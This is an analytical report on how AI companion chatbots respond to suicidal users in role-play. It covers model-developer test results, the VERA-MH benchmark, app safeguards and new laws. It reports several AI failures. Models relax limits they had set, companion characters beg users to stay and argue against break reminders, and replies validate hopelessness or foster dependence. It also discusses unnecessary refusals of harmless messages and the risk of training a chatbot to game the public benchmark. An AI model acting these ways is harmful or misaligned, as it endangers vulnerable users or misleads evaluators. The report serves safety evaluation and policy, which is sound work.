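A developer can also specify when a model's ordinary duties outweigh a role. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude and is central to its training. It directs Claude to point users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, regardless of instructions from the company that built the app. An instruction to remain the captain no matter what wouldn't override this. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour doesn't always match the document.

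Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives some idea of how large the gap is. The company's policy experts specified simulated users, including their aims and tactics, and another Claude model played them. A conversation passed only if Claude responded appropriately throughout. Anthropic tested the models through the API with no system prompt and on claude.ai with the consumer product's system prompt.

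| Claude model | Suicide and self-harm conversations handled appropriately, API | Same test, claude.ai | Gain on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 69% | 90% | 21 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% | 90% | 27 points |
| Fable 5 | 58% | 96% | 38 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% | 85% | 24 points |

The margins of error ranged from 6 to 14 points, so most of the differences between models could be due to chance, but the system prompt improved every score by more than 20 points. Among other things, the updated prompt tells Claude to keep its replies concise where appropriate, avoid naming methods and refer users to licensed professionals. Adding such instructions takes little effort, but this prompt is only used on claude.ai, so a companion app built on the same model has to write its own. Neither condition included a system prompt that cast Claude as a companion, so the test doesn't show whether the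 safety instructions would work as well alongside instructions to play a jealous lover.

Through the API, Opus 5 gave a harmless response to 99.28% of single messages about suicide and self-harm. If each reply in a twenty-reply conversation independently had that chance of being harmless, all twenty would be harmless in about 87% of conversations. The larger number of replies therefore can't easily explain the 69% score in the simulated conversations. However, that score measured whether responses were "appropriate", which is a stricter standard than "harmless", and the simulated users were trying to get the model to respond badly.

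Across several kinds of harm, Opus 5's failures were concentrated in requests presented as mock-ups, fiction or role-play. The later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a related weakness. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model occasionally helped before establishing what the user intended, and occasionally relaxed a limit it had already set. This is the kind of failure that would matter most in a long role-play.

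Opus 5 was less likely than Opus 4.8 to tell people who disclosed suicidal thoughts that it would always be there for them. Anthropic considers this more honest and thinks it may encourage users to look for help elsewhere. But Opus 5's replies were often too long for someone in distress, and it sometimes validated people's fears about seeking help while urging them to seek it. Validating those fears is a mild form of validating hopelessness, which is step 2 on the six-step scale.

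Further training can quickly change a model's scores. In October 2025, OpenAI compared the August version of ChatGPT's default model with an updated one. Compliance with its policy on emotional reliance rose from 50.7% to 97.6% of replies, and compliance on mental health rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. For messages expressing an intention to self-harm, compliance rose less, from 87.4% to 93.3%. According to OpenAI, the emotional-reliance test looks for replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT, and a language model does the grading. The company warns that these rates don't represent ordinary use. They also measure compliance with OpenAI's own rules, which may permit replies that a clinician would object to.

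OpenAI reports that its newer GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in serious cases where the danger emerges from the wider context rather than an explicit request. It also claims fewer unnecessary refusals. If both improvements hold in long role-play, users would face a milder tradeoff between safety and freedom than with older models, but the claim is about challenging requests in general, not role-play specifically.

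OpenAI instructs its models to take extra care with under-18s when a conversation involves self-harm, romantic or sexualised role-play, or requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Role-play with a devoted character can involve all three. The rule about secrecy is particularly useful because it applies before the user mentions suicide, when the character might agree to be the only one who knows about the unsafe behaviour.

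### Checking a character before release

A company that writes its own characters doesn't have to rely on the model developer's tests. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, published a free test of how chatbots respond to suicidal ideation. Clinicians helped design 100 simulated users, of whom 30 are at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and ten at none. Each user has two conversations with the chatbot, of up to 30 turns. A second language model then answers up to 35 short questions about each conversation, which cover whether the chatbot:

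- detected signs of risk
- asked questions to confirm the risk
- guided the user to human care
- was supportive and suitably validating
- acknowledged the limits of AI and avoided fuelling harmful behaviour

A character is most likely to fail the second item, because the captain would have to ask a question that doesn't belong in the story. The fourth should catch a chatbot that passes the others by reciting a hotline number and going silent. Clinicians who rated the same conversations had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77, and the automated judge agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other.

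Belli and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that testing one provider cost about $220. At that price, even a small company could test a model with and without a character's instructions, which would help separate the persona's effect from the model's. But every test conversation starts with no stored memories, and 30 turns is short for a companion chatbot. The test also doesn't cover anything outside the chatbot's text, such as pop-ups or human review. And because the simulated users are public, a company could train its chatbot to do well with them in particular.

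### Limits built into the app

Some measures work even if the model fails to recognise the danger, such as Anthropic's separate crisis classifier on claude.ai. OpenAI has gone further by moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. This addresses the main weakness of a banner, which is that the same model still writes the next reply.

Earlier evidence partly supports switching models. When Nicholls and colleagues gave the same delusional transcript to five models, two used the history to intervene more strongly. Switching to one of those would have helped, while switching to Grok would have made things worse. The new model also needs the conversation history to take account of what the user said at turn 30. The drawback for the user is that a chatbot character they love may suddenly sound unfamiliar during a crisis.

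OpenAI has also added gentle reminders to take a break during long sessions. A reminder interrupts the story, and the system can show it without interpreting what the user has written. But it can't do much if the character then begs the user to stay, as characters on several companion apps did in the study by De Freitas and colleagues. A sensible design would stop the character from arguing with the reminder.

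**Memory limits.** An app could drop old messages after a set number of turns or stop carrying memories into new chats. In *DelusionEval*, adding 350 earlier messages made replies to suicidal users worse, which suggests a shorter history might help. However, the deleted text could include the user's only clear statement of suicidal intent. Keeping a record of warning signs while deleting the pet names and vows would be safer, but nobody appears to have tested this on companion characters. Some users would also get around the limit, like the participant who pasted a personality description into each new chat.

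**A trusted person.** An app could ask users to name someone it may contact in an emergency. This might have helped the woman in Chatterjee's report, who had confided only in ChatGPT. Alerting someone the user has chosen is also less intrusive than calling the police. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. Some users have nobody to name, however, and others may stop confiding in the chatbot once they know it can alert someone. A false alarm, such as one over a fictional sailor's death, could also reveal a user's romantic role-play to their family.

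**Excluding minors.** Character.AI took the most drastic step in October 2025, when it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and gradually reduced the allowance. This removes the risk of drift for minors on that platform, provided that the company can tell who is a minor. A teenager who passes for an adult can still chat with the characters, without any protections meant for teenagers, and an adult mistaken for a minor loses access. Teenagers can also move to an app with fewer safeguards. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many did, or on how those who had relied on a character fared afterwards.

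### What the laws require

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing them from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. Companies must publish the protocol, which must include referring users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed when a company breaks this law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

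New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation and self-harm, including by referring users to crisis services. Operators must also tell all users, including adults, that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start and at least every three hours of continued use. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

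A referral is the clearest duty in both laws and the easiest to meet without changing the story. The Gavalas case suggests that a harmful role-play can continue despite hotline referrals. California's requirement to prevent suicidal content goes further because it should apply to what the character writes after the referral. But neither law specifies when a character must stop, and a company could reasonably be unsure whether a sailor's farewell counts as content about suicide.

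The three-hour interval is long for this kind of conversation. A user who sends one message a minute would reach turn 180 before the first reminder and turn 360 before the second. Someone who chats for two hours every night might never see a reminder after the opening notice. Telling users that a character isn't human may also do little for those who already know, as Sewell Setzer reportedly did.

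From July 2027, SB 243 also requires companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. This will give the public its first regular figures from companion apps, but a high number could mean good detection, many distressed users or many false alarms. The count would be much more informative alongside a sample of what the chatbot wrote after referrals.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 proposed a stronger response than either American law. If a user explicitly threatened suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the company would have to notify a guardian or emergency contact. The draft also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The rules now in force may differ from the draft.

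Human takeover would stop the character from continuing the scene but would be hard to provide at scale. Belli and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that 1.2 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT. Five minutes with each would take 100,000 hours a week, or the full-time work of 2,500 people, before counting any false alarms. A company could reduce the load by reserving takeover for the most urgent cases, but it would still have to detect them inside a story.

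### What protection can take away

A character who stops the role-play at the first mention of death may leave the user alone with the thought. Therapists in Judd and colleagues' study criticised a chatbot for rarely inviting users to keep talking after they disclosed a risk. The effect could be worse in a romance, where a sudden crisis script may make the user feel rejected by a partner. The captain could instead set the story aside in a sentence, ask directly about suicide, and keep talking while encouraging the user to contact someone. This would take more skill than a refusal, but the capped Llama and Qwen replies suggest that a model can stay warm while pointing the user toward other people.

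Users can also lose a companion when a company changes its product for reasons unrelated to their conduct. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play from its app, and many users described their companions as changed or gone. Moderators of a user forum posted crisis resources. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company soon restored the old model for paying customers. Users' distress is a reason to give them notice and time to adjust, as Character.AI did for about a month. It is a weaker reason to keep a character that encourages isolation, because users may be most attached to those characters.

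Limits on fiction affect a much larger group, most of whom face no danger. The best available figures come from Anthropic's tests of harmless single messages about suicide and self-harm. Opus 5 refused 0.09% of them through the API and 0.45% on claude.ai, where the system prompt made it safer. In a million such messages, that would mean about 4,500 unnecessary refusals instead of 900. The extra refusals are a small drawback compared with the improvement in conversations about real risk. But refusal rates don't capture other drawbacks, such as a reply that technically continues a novelist's scene but interrupts it with a hotline, or a dark character who becomes too mild to be worth writing about.

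Because of these drawbacks, different users may need different settings. The app could give more latitude to an adult who has said they are writing a tragedy, and it should check in earlier with someone who has ever mentioned their own suicidal thoughts. The exception for writers can't be permanent, because one participant in Moore and colleagues' study began with fiction and came to believe the character was real.

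### Effects on users' lives

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether any of these measures changed what later happened to users. The system cards and VERA-MH score replies to simulated users, and capping has been shown to work only in a laboratory. Safer replies may well help people in crisis, but replies that clinicians like could still drive some users to a worse app.

A trial could compare two safeguards by assigning them to users at random, so that no group goes unprotected. If the outcome were death by suicide, the trial would have to be enormous. For a standard trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

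n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

If one safeguard left the risk of suicide at 10 in 100,000 a year and another halved it, a study comparing them would need about 470,000 people in each group for a year. Detecting a smaller benefit would require many more. Large platforms have enough users for this, but they would need consent and a lawful way to learn who had died.

A trial could be smaller if it measured more common outcomes. Researchers could ask consenting users a week after a crisis message whether they had told anyone how they felt, whether their suicidal thoughts had eased and whether they had moved to another app. They would also need to follow up with people who stopped using the product, because otherwise a safeguard that drove away the most distressed users would look like a success.
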